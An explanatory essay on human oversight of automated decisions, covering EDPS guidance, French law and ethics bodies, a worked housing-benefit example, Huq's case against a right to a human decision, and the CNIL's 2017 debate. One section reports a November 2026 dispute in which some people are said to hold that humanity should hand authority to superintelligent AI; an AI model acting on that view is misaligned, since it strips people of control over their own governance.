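# Human oversight of algorithmic decisions: what it requires and how national ethics bodies define it

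## What does it mean for people to oversee an automated decision?

Human oversight of automated decisions means the arrangements by which people understand, monitor, correct and stop a system that decides about individuals or helps an official to decide. The question of oversight arises wherever an organisation handles many similar cases, such as when a benefits office checks entitlement, a university ranks applicants, a bank grants or refuses credit, or a radiology department reads scans. A computer can now produce all or most of the answer in each of these cases, and someone has to decide what people should still do.

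The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how the European Union's own institutions use personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) defines oversight as people actively supervising a system, assessing its outputs and, where necessary, intervening "by overriding, suspending, or disregarding an automated output". To override an output is to decide to depart from it. An earlier EDPS paper, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), calls oversight "meaningful" only if the person's involvement improves the decisions. By that standard, a person can watch the system constantly and have every formal power to intervene, yet still not provide meaningful oversight.

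### Algorithms, and systems that learn

An algorithm is a finite, unambiguous series of instructions that turns input data into a result. *Comment permettre à l’homme de garder la main ?* (Demiaux and Si Abdallah, 2017), a report for the French data protection authority (the CNIL), gives the example of a recipe, which turns ingredients into a dish. An algorithm doesn't have to use artificial intelligence. *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* (2024), a report by the Defender of Rights, the French ombudsman, also classes as an algorithm a spreadsheet that works out someone's entitlement to a benefit from fixed criteria.

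In a rule-based system, a person writes every instruction. The French income tax calculation works this way, and anyone who can read the code can find the line that produced a given figure. A learning system derives its rules from data instead. Demiaux and Si Abdallah use the example of a tiger. A small child can tell a tiger from a cat, but nobody can realistically write down every step of that recognition for a computer. So programmers supply thousands of photographs, some with the label "tiger" and some without, and the system derives its own criteria by comparing them.

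This makes learning systems more powerful, and harder to oversee. Their results depend on the examples they are trained on, so a system trained on only one kind of tiger may fail to recognise another. There may also be no line of code that explains a result. The Defender of Rights quotes the CNIL report's statement that even the designers "lose the ability to understand the logic behind the results produced". But rule-based and learning systems both take over tasks that people used to do, which is why Demiaux and Si Abdallah treat their social effects together, and why the EDPS counts rule-based software as automated decision-making.

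### How much of the decision the system makes

French administrative law classifies decisions by how much a person is involved in them. A fully automated decision rests on the system's output alone, with no human involvement in the individual case. The standard example is income tax, and data.gouv.fr's *Les algorithmes publics*, a government guide, says it affects 37 million households. In a partially automated decision, the output is one element among others, and a person has real influence on the result. The Defender of Rights gives the example of the disability compensation benefit, for which local authorities set the amount. In both cases the decision is legally the public body's own, so the body cannot defend itself in a dispute by blaming its software.

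"Decision support" describes the software's purpose, which is to give an official a score, ranking or recommendation. Whether the decision counts as partially or fully automated depends on what the official does with that output. The legal scholar Liane Huttner, whose work the Defender of Rights draws on, argues for classifying the use of an algorithm in a particular decision rather than the algorithm itself. On this view, the same program may support a decision in one office and make it in another.

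### One benefit claim, four designs

In a hypothetical case, Claire applies for a housing benefit of 200 euros a month. Her income is low enough to qualify, but in March her employer paid her several months of back pay at once, and the payroll file sent to the benefits office records it as ordinary monthly pay. Any system that relies on this file will overestimate her regular income.

Suppose first that an official makes the decision with the help of an automated score. The system rates Claire's entitlement as unlikely, but the official also has her payslips, notices the word "arrears" and awards the benefit. He can change the outcome before it takes effect, and he bases the decision on his own reading of the file. He cannot change the scoring formula or the payroll feed, so the next claimant with arrears will get the same poor rating. He is also a little less free than he looks, because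 a recommendation can, as the EDPS warns, steer people towards a conclusion before they have weighed anything themselves.

In the second design, the screen shows an output, such as "refuse", and the official presses a button to confirm it. Formally, she has the same power as her colleague, since she may decline to confirm and enter another result. Whether she ever does so depends on whether she can open the payslips, how many files she must clear by the evening, and whether her manager expects reasons for an override but not for a confirmation. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubts about it, also makes her more likely to confirm. If she presses the button every time without checking, the Defender of Rights holds that no human intervention has taken place and that the decision is fully automated, even if the procedure manual describes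 it differently.

The third office lets the system decide and has a person hear appeals. The refusal goes out overnight without any official seeing it. If Claire appeals, a caseworker opens the file, reads the payslips and can reverse the result. The caseworker has as much power over the case as the first official had, but only later and only if Claire asks. She has to suspect a mistake and meet the deadline, and she goes without 200 euros a month in the meantime. This arrangement doesn't help claimants who assume that the computer must be right. French credit scoring has followed a similar pattern since 2004, according to Demiaux and Si Abdallah, with a person re-examining unfavourable decisions on request.

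Finally, the system may decide while a team audits samples. If the office refuses 20,000 claims a year, the auditors might draw one in ten at random, the rate the EDPS gives as an example. If the payroll fault has affected 300 people, the sample will contain about 30 of their files. That is enough to reveal a pattern, and the team can have the rule rewritten for everyone. But the sample has only a one-in-ten chance of including Claire's file, and even then the auditors can reverse her refusal only if their mandate lets them reopen cases. A sample can also miss a rare fault entirely. If the fault had affected only five people, the chance of drawing none of their files would be 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 per cent.

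The EDPS criticises sampling in general terms because it happens after the harm and can leave errors in the remaining files unnoticed. It suggests making the sample cover different groups of people, checking more files where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, using the findings to improve the system and staff training, and being open about the method. These measures make it more likely that a fault will be found, but they don't help people whose files are not checked, which is a reason to combine audits with appeals. French law takes a similar approach to fully automated administrative decisions by requiring the public body to keep control of the processing and a person to be available on appeal.

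### Levels and phases of control

The first three offices rely on case-level control, which is human control over a single decision. The fourth relies on system-level control, which covers a system's design, its operation and its results across many decisions. The Defender of Rights makes the same distinction between "individual" and "system" controls.

Neither level of oversight can replace the other. A caseworker who corrects thirty refusals like Claire's but tells nobody leaves the fault in place. If an audit team repairs the rule in December, the repair comes too late to help anyone pay April's rent. The two levels help each other if the organisation connects them, and several items in the EDPS checklist are ways to do so. For instance, offices should record and analyse every override, and use feedback from the people affected when they update the system. Operators should also have the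 checklist's "stop-the-line" authority, which lets someone who handles individual cases halt the whole system if they suspect a general fault, without fear of reprisal.

The Defender of Rights describes three phases of system-level control: design, operation, and later tests and audits. These phases can overlap, since an audit may take place while the system runs.

At the design stage, people decide what the system will do and on what grounds. In Claire's case, somebody chose to read income from a payroll file and to treat one month's pay as typical. Such choices may look technical but can have large effects. The Defender of Rights describes how Sciences Po Bordeaux, a political science institute, ranks applicants with its own algorithm instead of the education ministry's tool. The institute's algorithm scores the gap between a pupil's marks and the class average, and it favours pupils on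 grants and those from schools in an outreach scheme. Its designer, Vincent Tiberj, calls this "a sociological choice". In 2023, pupils from the outreach scheme made up 19 per cent of eligible applicants under the institute's algorithm, against 3 per cent under the ministry's tool. Pupils on grants made up 12 per cent, against 5 per cent.

Nobody writes the final rules of a learning system, but people still set its objective, select and label the training data, and choose the measures of success. One measure is the rate of false positives, cases in which the system detects something that is not there. A benefits office that wants few wrongful accusations of fraud will watch that rate closely, while one that mainly wants to recover money may care more about the frauds it misses.

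During operation, people monitor performance and stop the system if it goes wrong. Someone in Claire's office might notice that refusals doubled in March and halt the run. Afterwards, people audit the decisions for errors and biases that nobody caught at the time, for example by comparing a batch of refusals with the payslips. The Defender of Rights considers these two phases especially important when an organisation updates a learning system, because the system's rules can change and introduce new errors or discrimination.

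Which phase of oversight matters most is open to argument. The EDPS regards real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential, because a person can still step in before an output takes effect. That reasoning is convincing for a single bad output, but less so for a fault or preference in the rules. At Sciences Po Bordeaux, for example, the choice of formula had already changed who counted as eligible. The EDPS checklist seems to support this reservation, since it advises against putting into service any system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly.

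### Control, intervention and oversight in the law

Legal texts use several words for all this, largely because they come from laws with different purposes. The Defender of Rights lists three.

Article 47 of the French Data Protection Act of 1978, in its present form, requires the body that runs the processing to have "control" of it. The French word, *maîtrise*, is closer to mastery than to checking. During debate on the 2018 reform of the Act, an amendment in the Assemblée nationale specified that the purpose of this control was to enable the administration to explain to the person concerned, in detail and in intelligible form, how it applied the processing to them. The institution therefore has a duty to understand the processing it uses.

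Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, uses the term "human intervention" and starts from the individual who faces an automated decision and wants a person to look at it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 uses "human oversight" for a requirement that high-risk systems be designed and used so that people can supervise them effectively while they run.

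The Defender of Rights treats the three terms as interchangeable. This is convenient for a survey, but an organisation can meet one of these demands and fail another. For example, an agency might explain its algorithm fully but have no staff with the power to override it. Another might review every appeal carefully but not know how its learning system has changed over time. It is clearer to use "human intervention" for a person's action in an individual case, before the decision or on appeal, and "human oversight" for the whole set of arrangements.

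### The French institutions and the force of their words

France has argued about these questions since the 1970s, through institutions whose legal weight differs a good deal.

The Constitutional Council reviews whether laws comply with the Constitution, and its rulings bind all public authorities. In 2018 it approved, with conditions, the rules under which administrations may take fully automated decisions. The Conseil d'État is the highest administrative court and the government's legal adviser. Its judgments are binding, unlike its studies. A 2014 study proposed criteria for judging whether human intervention is effective, but ten years later the Defender of Rights reported that nobody had acted on the proposal.

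The CNIL (Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés) is the data protection regulator. The CNIL's *Tables Informatique et Libertés* (2023), a digest of its own practice, lists formal notices and sanctions among the measures it can take against organisations. In 2016 the Law for a Digital Republic also gave it the task of leading reflection on the ethical questions that digital technology raises. That task led to the 2017 report, which the CNIL's *How can humans keep the upper hand?* (2017) announced in English as the outcome of a public debate. The CNIL only advises in this role. Demiaux and Si Abdallah write that the report is meant to inform public decisions, not replace them.

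The Defender of Rights is an independent authority that protects people in their dealings with public services. It investigates complaints and publishes recommendations, which administrations can reject.

Two ethics committees complete the list. The CCNE, the national ethics committee for the life and health sciences, dates from 1983. Its *Rapport d’activité 2023-2024* describes it as a consultative body whose opinions public decision-makers are not bound to follow, and as an independent public institution since 2017. However, *Autorités administratives indépendantes et libertés*, by Debaets, Palma-Amalric and Schmitz, classes it among the bodies that call themselves independent but are not on the statutory list of independent authorities.

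In December 2019 the government set up a pilot committee on digital technology, the CNPEN, under the CCNE's auspices. It produced nine opinions, including one with the CCNE on artificial intelligence in medical diagnosis. A decree of 23 May 2024 replaced it with a permanent body, the CCNEN, which is also purely advisory. According to the CCNE du Numérique's *Création du C.C.N.E. du Numérique* (2024), the CCNEN has twenty members besides its president and can choose its own subjects or take questions from the President of the Republic, ministers, universities and others.

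Advice of this kind can still become law. The CCNE says some of its opinions have had an undeniable effect, usually through legislation, and includes among them its opinion on opening assisted reproduction to single women and female couples. Demiaux and Si Abdallah call ethics a scout for the law, because Parliament usually has possible legislation in mind when it asks an institution for ethical reflection.

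## Why keep human judgement in decisions that a machine could make?

Human oversight takes time and money, so it is worth having only if people improve the decisions they oversee or protect something else of value. Defenders of human judgement say that a person can answer for a decision, notice an unusual case, listen to objections, change their mind and learn where the rules go wrong. Critics reply that officials are often less accurate and less consistent than a formula, so adding a person can make the results worse. Huq (2020), a law professor at the University of Chicago, makes the critics' case in detail in *A Right to a Human Decision* and denies that people have a general right to a human decision when the state grants benefits or uses coercion.

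### Where formulas beat experts

The comparison is older than learning systems. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs up each case, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines recorded facts in a fixed way. Meehl expected formulas to be more accurate, and Huq cites a good deal of later evidence that they are. A 2005 meta-analysis of earlier studies found that formulas predicted most accurately whether sex offenders would reoffend. In a study of domestic violence cases, Richard Berk and colleagues found that about 20 per cent of the defendants whom judges released were repeat offenders, and estimated that machine-led decisions could halve that share. Huq also cites Jon Kleinberg and colleagues for a similar advantage in bail decisions, which determine whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail.

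Bail also shows why such comparisons are difficult. A court can learn whether a defendant would offend on release only by releasing them, so researchers have to estimate what the jailed defendants would have done. Another difficulty, which Dancy (2026) notes in *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, is that risk tools rely on proxies for crime such as arrest or conviction, and the police don't arrest everyone who breaks the law. A tool can therefore predict arrests very well but crime less well.

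Some of the evidence on consistency comes from sentencing. American federal judges had to follow sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a very elementary algorithm, until the Supreme Court made them non-binding in 2005. Differences between judges then grew sharply. One study found that they had doubled, so that a defendant assigned to a harsh judge might receive six months more. Some studies also found wider racial disparities. Huq concedes that a disparity doesn't prove a system wrong, because whether two offenders deserve different sentences depends on why we punish. Still, it is hard to think of a theory of punishment that would justify making a sentence depend on which judge hears the case.

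A fixed rule also leaves less room for favouritism, since an official can't bend it for a friend. But if the training data contain a prejudice, the system will apply that prejudice just as evenly. Huq replies that a central team can correct a biased system for everyone at once, while nobody can quickly make thousands of officials fairer. That is an advantage only if someone looks for the bias and has the authority to remove it.

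### Someone has to answer for the decision

A public body that takes away a person's income owes them an explanation and, if it was wrong, a remedy. A computer cannot resign, apologise or pay compensation, so people have to answer for its decisions. They can do this without making each decision themselves, as a finance minister answers for millions of tax bills that no official has read. The need for someone to answer therefore doesn't prove that a person must make the decision, although that is the usual conclusion.

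However, answering for a decision requires someone to understand it. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum raised this difficulty in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972). He discusses Mathlab, a program that did applied mathematics. Programming errors aside, a user who rejected one of Mathlab's answers was rejecting a particular mathematical theory, and could argue about that theory. But governments and armies also relied on programs that were "enormous patchworks of programming techniques", with no theory behind them that anyone could explain. Weizenbaum's examples included the systems that selected targets in Vietnam. An official who adopts the output of such a program cannot give the reasons for it, even if they can take the blame.

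Adding a human signature doesn't solve this problem. *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), a post on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, discusses a plan in Nevada for disputed unemployment benefits. A tool analyses the hearing transcript and documents, then recommends that the state approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee reviews the recommendation and signs or revises it. The plan was meant to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. The referee would be formally answerable for each ruling but would have very little time to form an independent view. Disagreeing with the tool also triggers an investigation, which is useful for finding faults but may make it easier to agree.

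Green (2021) warns that reliance on human overseers can let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm their algorithms do. He proposes institutional oversight instead, under which an agency would have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. It could adopt the system only after democratic review and approval of that justification. This puts responsibility on the people who chose the system, who usually have the power to change it. The CNIL's 2017 report also raised the concern that responsibility becomes diluted when many people share it. Accountability is therefore mainly a reason for humans to control the rules and for someone to have the authority to correct individual mistakes.

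### The case that the rules did not foresee

Individual justice is the idea that a decision should fit the particular person. Every rule sorts people by a limited number of facts, and sooner or later a fact it leaves out will matter more in somebody's case. Defenders of individual justice argue that only a human being will notice a fact that nobody planned for.

A state agency in Arkansas used to send nurses to assess how much home care disabled residents needed, then replaced the visits with an algorithm. Calo and Citron recount in *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) that the system reduced an amputee's care because he had "no foot problems". The algorithm's rule was at fault, and a nurse visiting him would not have made that mistake. Huq describes another Arkansas case, taken from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, in which the data were at fault. Catherine Taylor lost federal housing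 assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the error came to light only when one conscientious official looked into it.

Psychologists call an exceptional fact of this kind a "broken leg", because a broken leg would upset even an excellent prediction that someone will go to the cinema tonight. But people also mistake ordinary facts for exceptional ones. Huq cites two studies of probation officers who could override a risk tool when they thought a case was special. In both, the overrides made predictions of reoffending less accurate overall.

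This evidence weighs heavily against letting officials adjust predictions freely, but less heavily against human judgement in the Arkansas cases. A probation officer who senses that an offender has changed is making another prediction on thin evidence, while a nurse who sees that a foot is missing has found a fact that anyone can check. The argument for human judgement is therefore strongest where someone can point to a checkable fact outside the system's data. An appeal will often be enough to reveal such a fact, but it won't be enough for a man who has to manage without care while he waits. Where harm comes quickly, a person should look at the case before the decision takes effect.

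Another version of the argument applies even if the machine makes no mistakes. In *Beyond "Fairness"*, Sabera objects that risk tools in criminal justice infringe a right to be treated as an individual, however accurate they are. Sabera relies on negative retributivism, the view that nobody should be punished more than they deserve for what they have done. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, similarly contrasts predictions drawn from whole populations with the law's traditional attention to the person in court. Dancy's list of factors that can raise a risk score includes parental neglect, experience of domestic violence and the criminality of relatives, none of which the offender chose.

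Huq replies that people generalise too, and that nobody minds when the state relies on population statistics to require seat belts or vaccines. He does see a difference when the state assigns blame for something in the past, and explains it with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. Huq's laptop screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. A friend walks past and sees that it is blue, while Huq, who is elsewhere, bets that it is. Both may be right, but only the friend would have believed something different if the screen had been red. A penalty based on such a bet does not depend on what the person did, so it gives nobody a reason to behave well. Huq thinks this matters to the state, which wants to deter crime, but gives the individual no ground for complaint.

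That last step seems too quick. Someone who serves a longer sentence because of her relatives' records can complain that she could have done nothing to avoid the extra time, whatever the effect on deterrence. But she could make the same complaint about a judge who reasoned from the same statistics without a computer. She objects to the grounds of the decision, so having a human decide answers her objection only if the human uses better grounds.

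### A hearing and reasons

American law requires the government to give people notice and a chance to be heard before it deprives them of important interests. Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) describes how automation can make both requirements meaningless. People who don't know why a system ruled against them can't prepare an answer, and some never ask for a hearing. The benefits systems of Colorado and Texas kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step, so a reviewer could not reconstruct the decision. Hearing officers also tended to presume that the computer was right.

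An expert witness could show that a program was faulty, but Citron expects the courts' test for extra procedures to be an obstacle. Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), judges have weighed the cost of such a procedure against its benefit. Suppose finding the payroll fault in Claire's housing benefit case costs 100,000 euros. Her claim is worth 2,400 euros a year, so a court that looks at her case alone will refuse to pay for the inquiry. If the fault has affected 300 people, they lose a total of 720,000 euros a year. Courts that hear each case separately can therefore leave a fault undiscovered even when the combined losses would justify the inquiry.

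The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the right to be heard in *State v. Loomis* (2016), where an offender challenged the use of a risk score at his sentencing. According to Huq, the court allowed the score partly because it used only public data and data the defendant had supplied, which he could deny or explain. The court also held that the score could not determine whether he could live safely under supervision in the community. But the defendant also wanted to challenge the weight the formula gave the data, and being able to correct the data did not let him do that.

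Huq doubts that any of this requires a human decision-maker. Many official acts come without reasons, such as the Supreme Court's refusals to hear appeals. A criminal court may be as baffling as an algorithm to a defendant without legal training. A hearing before a person can also be undignified, since a powerful stranger may air someone's failings in public, decide in a hurry or take a dislike to them. Some benefit claimants might prefer a machine that doesn't judge them. Huq suspects that the wish for a human decision-maker may be little more than an aesthetic preference, which our children may not share. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) likewise suggests that the public may one day call for government decisions by AI.

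Huq is persuasive about dignity, which depends a good deal on how the office treats people. He is less persuasive when he argues that machine decisions are already reasoned because their designers had reasons. Those reasons may justify treating one month's pay as typical, but they don't address Claire's point that this payment was arrears. Her objection needs a person or system that can take account of a reason the designers didn't expect and change the result because of it. In 2020 this nearly always required a person. The Nevada tool, which works from hearing transcripts, suggests that software may eventually do part of this work. For now, the argument supports giving everybody notice and usable reasons, and giving those who object access to a person with the time and authority to change the result.

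### Changing minds and changing rules

People who argue about a case sometimes decide that they were pursuing the wrong goal. For example, a housing panel that set out to reward long residence might hear from a woman who had fled a violent husband, and conclude that length of residence was a poor test of need. People also set a learning system's objective, but Weizenbaum feared that they would stop asking "is it good?" and ask "will it work?" instead.

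Huq accepts part of this. Designers must specify a system's goals fully, but a law can leave its goals partly open for judges to develop as new cases arise. He also sees value in leaving some discretion at the end of the process, because it limits lawmakers' power to define the law completely. But he points out that a legislature or another body can revise the rules just as well, so this gives no individual a right to a human decision in her own case. That seems correct for routine benefit claims. Where the standard is unsettled, however, the people who revise it need to argue about real cases and not just look at statistics.

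Front-line officials gain practical knowledge from their work, such as that employers report arrears as pay or that a question on a form confuses people. Calo and Citron argue that this expertise is a large part of the justification for giving agencies power, and that agencies give it up when they automate. Citron adds that the loss can begin before a system makes any decisions. Programmers alter rules when they translate them into code, often without meaning to, and the public never sees the altered version. Citron cites a legal services worker who said that technology specialists in Massachusetts talked officials out of benefit policies that would have been expensive to automate.

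An agency can preserve this knowledge without involving an official in every case. It is better for experienced officials to decide a random sample of cases themselves, without first seeing the algorithm's output, and to have a say in changing the rules. Appeals alone are not enough, because people who receive too much money seldom complain.

### Huq's case against a general right

Huq answers the arguments for human judgement one by one, and also argues that human review can be "undue process", a safeguard that harms the people it is supposed to protect more than it helps them. Suppose, for example, that a system decides 10,000 claims and gets 5 per cent of them wrong, or 500. A reviewer checks every decision, corrects 60 per cent of the errors and wrongly reverses 4 per cent of the sound decisions. She corrects 300 errors but introduces 380 new ones, so the total rises from 500 to 580.

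In general, if *e* is the system's error rate, *c* the share of errors that the reviewer corrects and *f* the share of correct decisions that she spoils, review reduces the number of errors only when

*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

The more accurate a machine is, the harder it is for a human reviewer to improve on its decisions. If the machine is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the reviewer reduces errors only if she is more than 19 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one. If it is wrong 1 per cent of the time, she must be more than 99 times as likely.

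Huq expects that limiting review to people who appeal against a refusal would also disappoint. Alongside the Catherine Taylors, some applicants, whom he calls Elizabeth Taylors, will appeal even though they deserved their refusal, and a caseworker can't always tell them apart. Wealth and education may also be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case. Suppose that 300 of 2,000 refusals are wrong, and that a caseworker judges four appeals in five correctly. If half of the wrongly refused appeal and a tenth of the others do, she corrects 120 wrong refusals and overturns 34 correct ones, a clear gain. If only a tenth of each group appeals, she corrects 24 wrong refusals and still overturns 34 correct ones.

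So the value of an appeal depends on who uses it, which an office can influence. Clear reasons for a decision help people see when they have a good case, and help with the paperwork matters most to those who would otherwise give up. Counting all errors equally is also a choice. Huq is right that money paid to the wrong person could have gone to someone in need, but 200 euros a month means more to Claire than to the benefits office.

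Huq's remaining objections concern usefulness. When the law lists exactly which facts count, new facts may be irrelevant, as a driver's excuse is to a speed limit. Time spent on single cases also leaves less time for testing the system. Huq would prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", made by a system that does not rely on flawed data, meets the industry's common standards and respects due process, privacy and equality. He would tell someone like Catherine Taylor that an error alone does not wrong her, since even criminal courts accept that they will convict some innocent people. However, criminal courts also allow convicted people to appeal.

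Huq's argument succeeds against a universal right to a human decision, but it does not rule out such a right in particular kinds of case. He himself would keep machines away from questions with a moral element and from any task where nobody can measure the outcome that matters, such as what a teacher contributes to a class.

### If the machine were always more accurate

Machines can be said to make fewer mistakes than people only where there is a correct answer to compare their decisions with. There is a correct answer to whether an applicant's income falls below a limit, but there is no agreed measure of how much mercy an offender should receive. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) argues that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations, which the case for replacing flawed humans overlooks.

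Where there is a correct answer, most of the case for routine overrides would disappear. A system that is better on average could still be wrong about Claire, so a way to present new facts would still have some value. Accountability would still be needed, because somebody has to choose the system's purpose and check that it stays accurate when wages or laws change. People would also still be owed reasons, but none of this would require an official to decide each case afresh.

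Weizenbaum's main objection would still stand. His 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* separates deciding from choosing. Just Tech's summary of the book describes deciding as a calculation that someone can program, and choosing as the product of judgement, which can take in non-mathematical factors such as emotions. The computer scientist John McCarthy read the book as a claim that computers could never reason as well as people. Weizenbaum denied this in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976). He saw no limit to how intelligent a computer might become, but thought its intelligence would remain alien to some human affairs because it would not have grown up as a human being.

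McCarthy and Weizenbaum disagreed about psychotherapy. McCarthy saw no objection to a machine that cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" some disorders, and asked what patients lost in exchange. He feared that a machine therapist would teach patients to regard themselves as objects. This is an argument for having a person in every case, however accurate the machine. It is less clear how far the argument extends. Weizenbaum accepted that a surgeon must keep some psychological distance while cutting, and a tax assessment hardly needs more intimacy than an operation. His worry applies best where the relationship is part of the service, as in therapy, and perhaps where a court tells someone that they have done wrong.

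### The dispute of November 2026

Leaders of AI companies argued publicly over a similar question in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by the news site Axios on 25 November, Madison Mills (2026) reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She wrote that, on this view, refusing to hand over authority becomes irrational or even unethical once AI demonstrably prevents disasters or cures diseases better than people do. She quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February that society will want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said that people would want to stay in charge of many decisions even if they made those decisions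 less well. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected any "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for people to keep agency over the future.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that Axios had blurred the difference between governing society and completing a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, *Newsweek*). He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without "actually doing anything different in their products" (quoted in Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Axios stood by its report, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*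 (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

The distinction between governing and completing a task is useful for cars and drugs, but public administration can involve both at once. A system can process a housing benefit claim from beginning to end, and if it refuses the claim, that refusal is also an act of government towards the claimant.

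## What did France's 2017 national debate on algorithms conclude?

From January to October 2017, the CNIL ran a public debate in France about which decisions people should hand over to machines. Demiaux and Si Abdallah summarized the results in a December report on how humans can keep the upper hand. They concluded that everyone who designs, buys or uses an algorithm should have a duty to keep questioning it. They also made the bolder suggestion that people might oversee some systems by examining whole series of decisions instead of each one.

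### Sixty partners and a Saturday in Montpellier

The CNIL thought no single committee could know enough about health, education, marketing and security to settle these questions. It therefore invited any interested organisation to hold its own event and report back. Sixty partners accepted, including a federation of insurers, several trade unions and the culture ministry. They held 45 events, 27 of them in Paris, and about 3,000 people attended. Some partners also ran surveys. In one by the managers' union CFE-CGC, 63 per cent of the 1,263 members who replied feared a loss of human control, while 52 per cent saw an advantage in judging all job applications by the same criteria.

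Demiaux and Si Abdallah then combined the accounts with published research, and they admit that this involved choices. The method worked well for collecting arguments from people who knew their own field, but it could not measure how much support each argument had, because the partners and most of their audiences were self-selected.

The CNIL held a one-day citizens' panel in Montpellier on 14 October to hear from people without a professional interest. It advertised for volunteers in the press, on social media and through neighbourhood councils, according to its full record of the day, *Concertation citoyenne sur les enjeux éthiques liés à la place des algorithmes* (2017). Thirty-seven people came, of whom 62 per cent were men and 37 per cent were managers. They spent the morning learning about algorithms, then split into four groups to discuss medicine, recruitment, the internet and university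 admissions. Each group wrote recommendations, and members of the other groups marked whether they were for, against or indifferent.

In the day's best-known result, 95 per cent backed human control over the development of algorithms. The medical group had proposed that developers "keep control" over which algorithms they develop and how people use them. Five per cent were indifferent and nobody was against, but the statement was so general that it is hard to see why anyone would oppose it.

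The recruitment group's proposals were more specific, but the votes on them conflict. Ninety-seven per cent agreed that a human should make the final hiring decision. Yet only 34 per cent opposed the group's proposal that people draw up a shortlist and an algorithm make the final choice, while 19 per cent supported it and 47 per cent were indifferent. Anyone who firmly objected to machines making the final decision should have opposed it. Haste may explain part of the conflict, since each participant had 45 minutes to read and rate more than thirty proposals.

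The volunteers were also less wary of algorithms than the French public from the start. The CNIL's *Événement de lancement du cycle de débats publics sur les enjeux éthiques* (2017), the minutes of the debate's opening event, reports a survey by the polling firm IFOP in which 53 per cent of French people thought algorithms were more a source of error than reliable. Only 23 per cent of the Montpellier participants thought so when they arrived. By the evening the figure had risen to 32 per cent, a change of about three people.

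A panel like this can raise objections and ideas that specialists have missed, and it can show how people reason once they have had time to learn about a subject. It can't measure what share of the French public holds an opinion, so the most useful parts of the Montpellier record are the participants' arguments, especially those about university admissions.

### Six issues, with human autonomy first

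The debate produced six ethical issues:

- **Human autonomy.** People who delegate decisions to machines may lose the habit of judging and of taking responsibility.
- **Bias, discrimination and exclusion.** A system can repeat past discrimination without its designers knowing. In 2016 it emerged that a fast delivery service from Amazon left out mostly Black districts of several American cities, although the company had used no racial data.
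- **Personalisation.** Detailed profiles can serve individuals well but weaken things that people share, such as political debate or the pooling of risk in insurance.
- **The amount of data.** Learning systems need a great deal of it, while the law tells organisations to collect as little personal data as possible.
- **The quality of data.** A data set may be too small, biased or irrelevant, and users may trust the results anyway.
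- **Human identity.** Humanoid robots can arouse affection, and machines may come to share in human choices so closely that it is unclear what remains distinctively human.

The issue of autonomy bears most directly on oversight. Demiaux and Si Abdallah use two criteria to judge how sensitive it is to delegate a task to an algorithm. The first is the task's impact on people. Alphabetizing computer files affects hardly anyone, but a diagnosis can be a matter of life and death. The second is the type of system, particularly whether it develops its own criteria and can satisfactorily explain its results. The admissions software APB had a large impact but followed rules that people had written. A spam filter learns from the messages that users report, but its mistakes usually do little harm. A learning system that diagnoses patients is sensitive by both criteria.

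This scale helps an organisation see where it most needs oversight. But it rates one task at a time, so it can miss harm that comes from many people using the same system, which the authors discuss separately. They borrow an example from Cathy O'Neil, who imagines a program that plans her children's meals. The program is harmless when one family uses it, but if millions did, some foods would become expensive and the producers of others might go out of business. Navigation apps already have similar effects, because they can send so many drivers down the same streets that they undermine a city's traffic policy. No single meal or journey is worth appealing, so only system-level control can deal with the problem.

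### When advice becomes the decision

French law allows only doctors to make diagnoses and only judges to give rulings, so suppliers present software for these professions as "decision support". Demiaux and Si Abdallah doubt that this label settles who really decides. In 2017 they were still cautious about the claim that a system could diagnose certain cancers better than doctors. But if one could, a doctor who departed from its advice would take a personal risk, and the machine would become the real decision-maker even though the doctor signs. Holding the doctor liable would settle who is legally responsible, but the doctor might still come to feel that someone else had made the decision.

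Participants in the debate used IBM's medical system Watson as the test case. In a 2016 trial at the University of North Carolina, Watson recommended the same treatment as cancer specialists in 99 per cent of 1,000 cases. The report on the debate warns that IBM had promoted such results heavily. Even if the figure is right, a doctor who agrees with a system 99 times out of 100 gets little practice in disagreeing with it. IBM said that it controlled what Watson learned because people supervised its training. Researchers replied that nobody could yet explain the results of the newest learning systems. A doctor using one would therefore get advice without any reasons to weigh.

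There is still a case for keeping the doctor involved. The entrepreneur Rand Hindi told the launch event that AI systems make fewer errors than people but make some that no person would, citing a crash involving a self-driving Tesla. A less accurate human can catch these errors if they are obvious to a person and the human is still paying attention.

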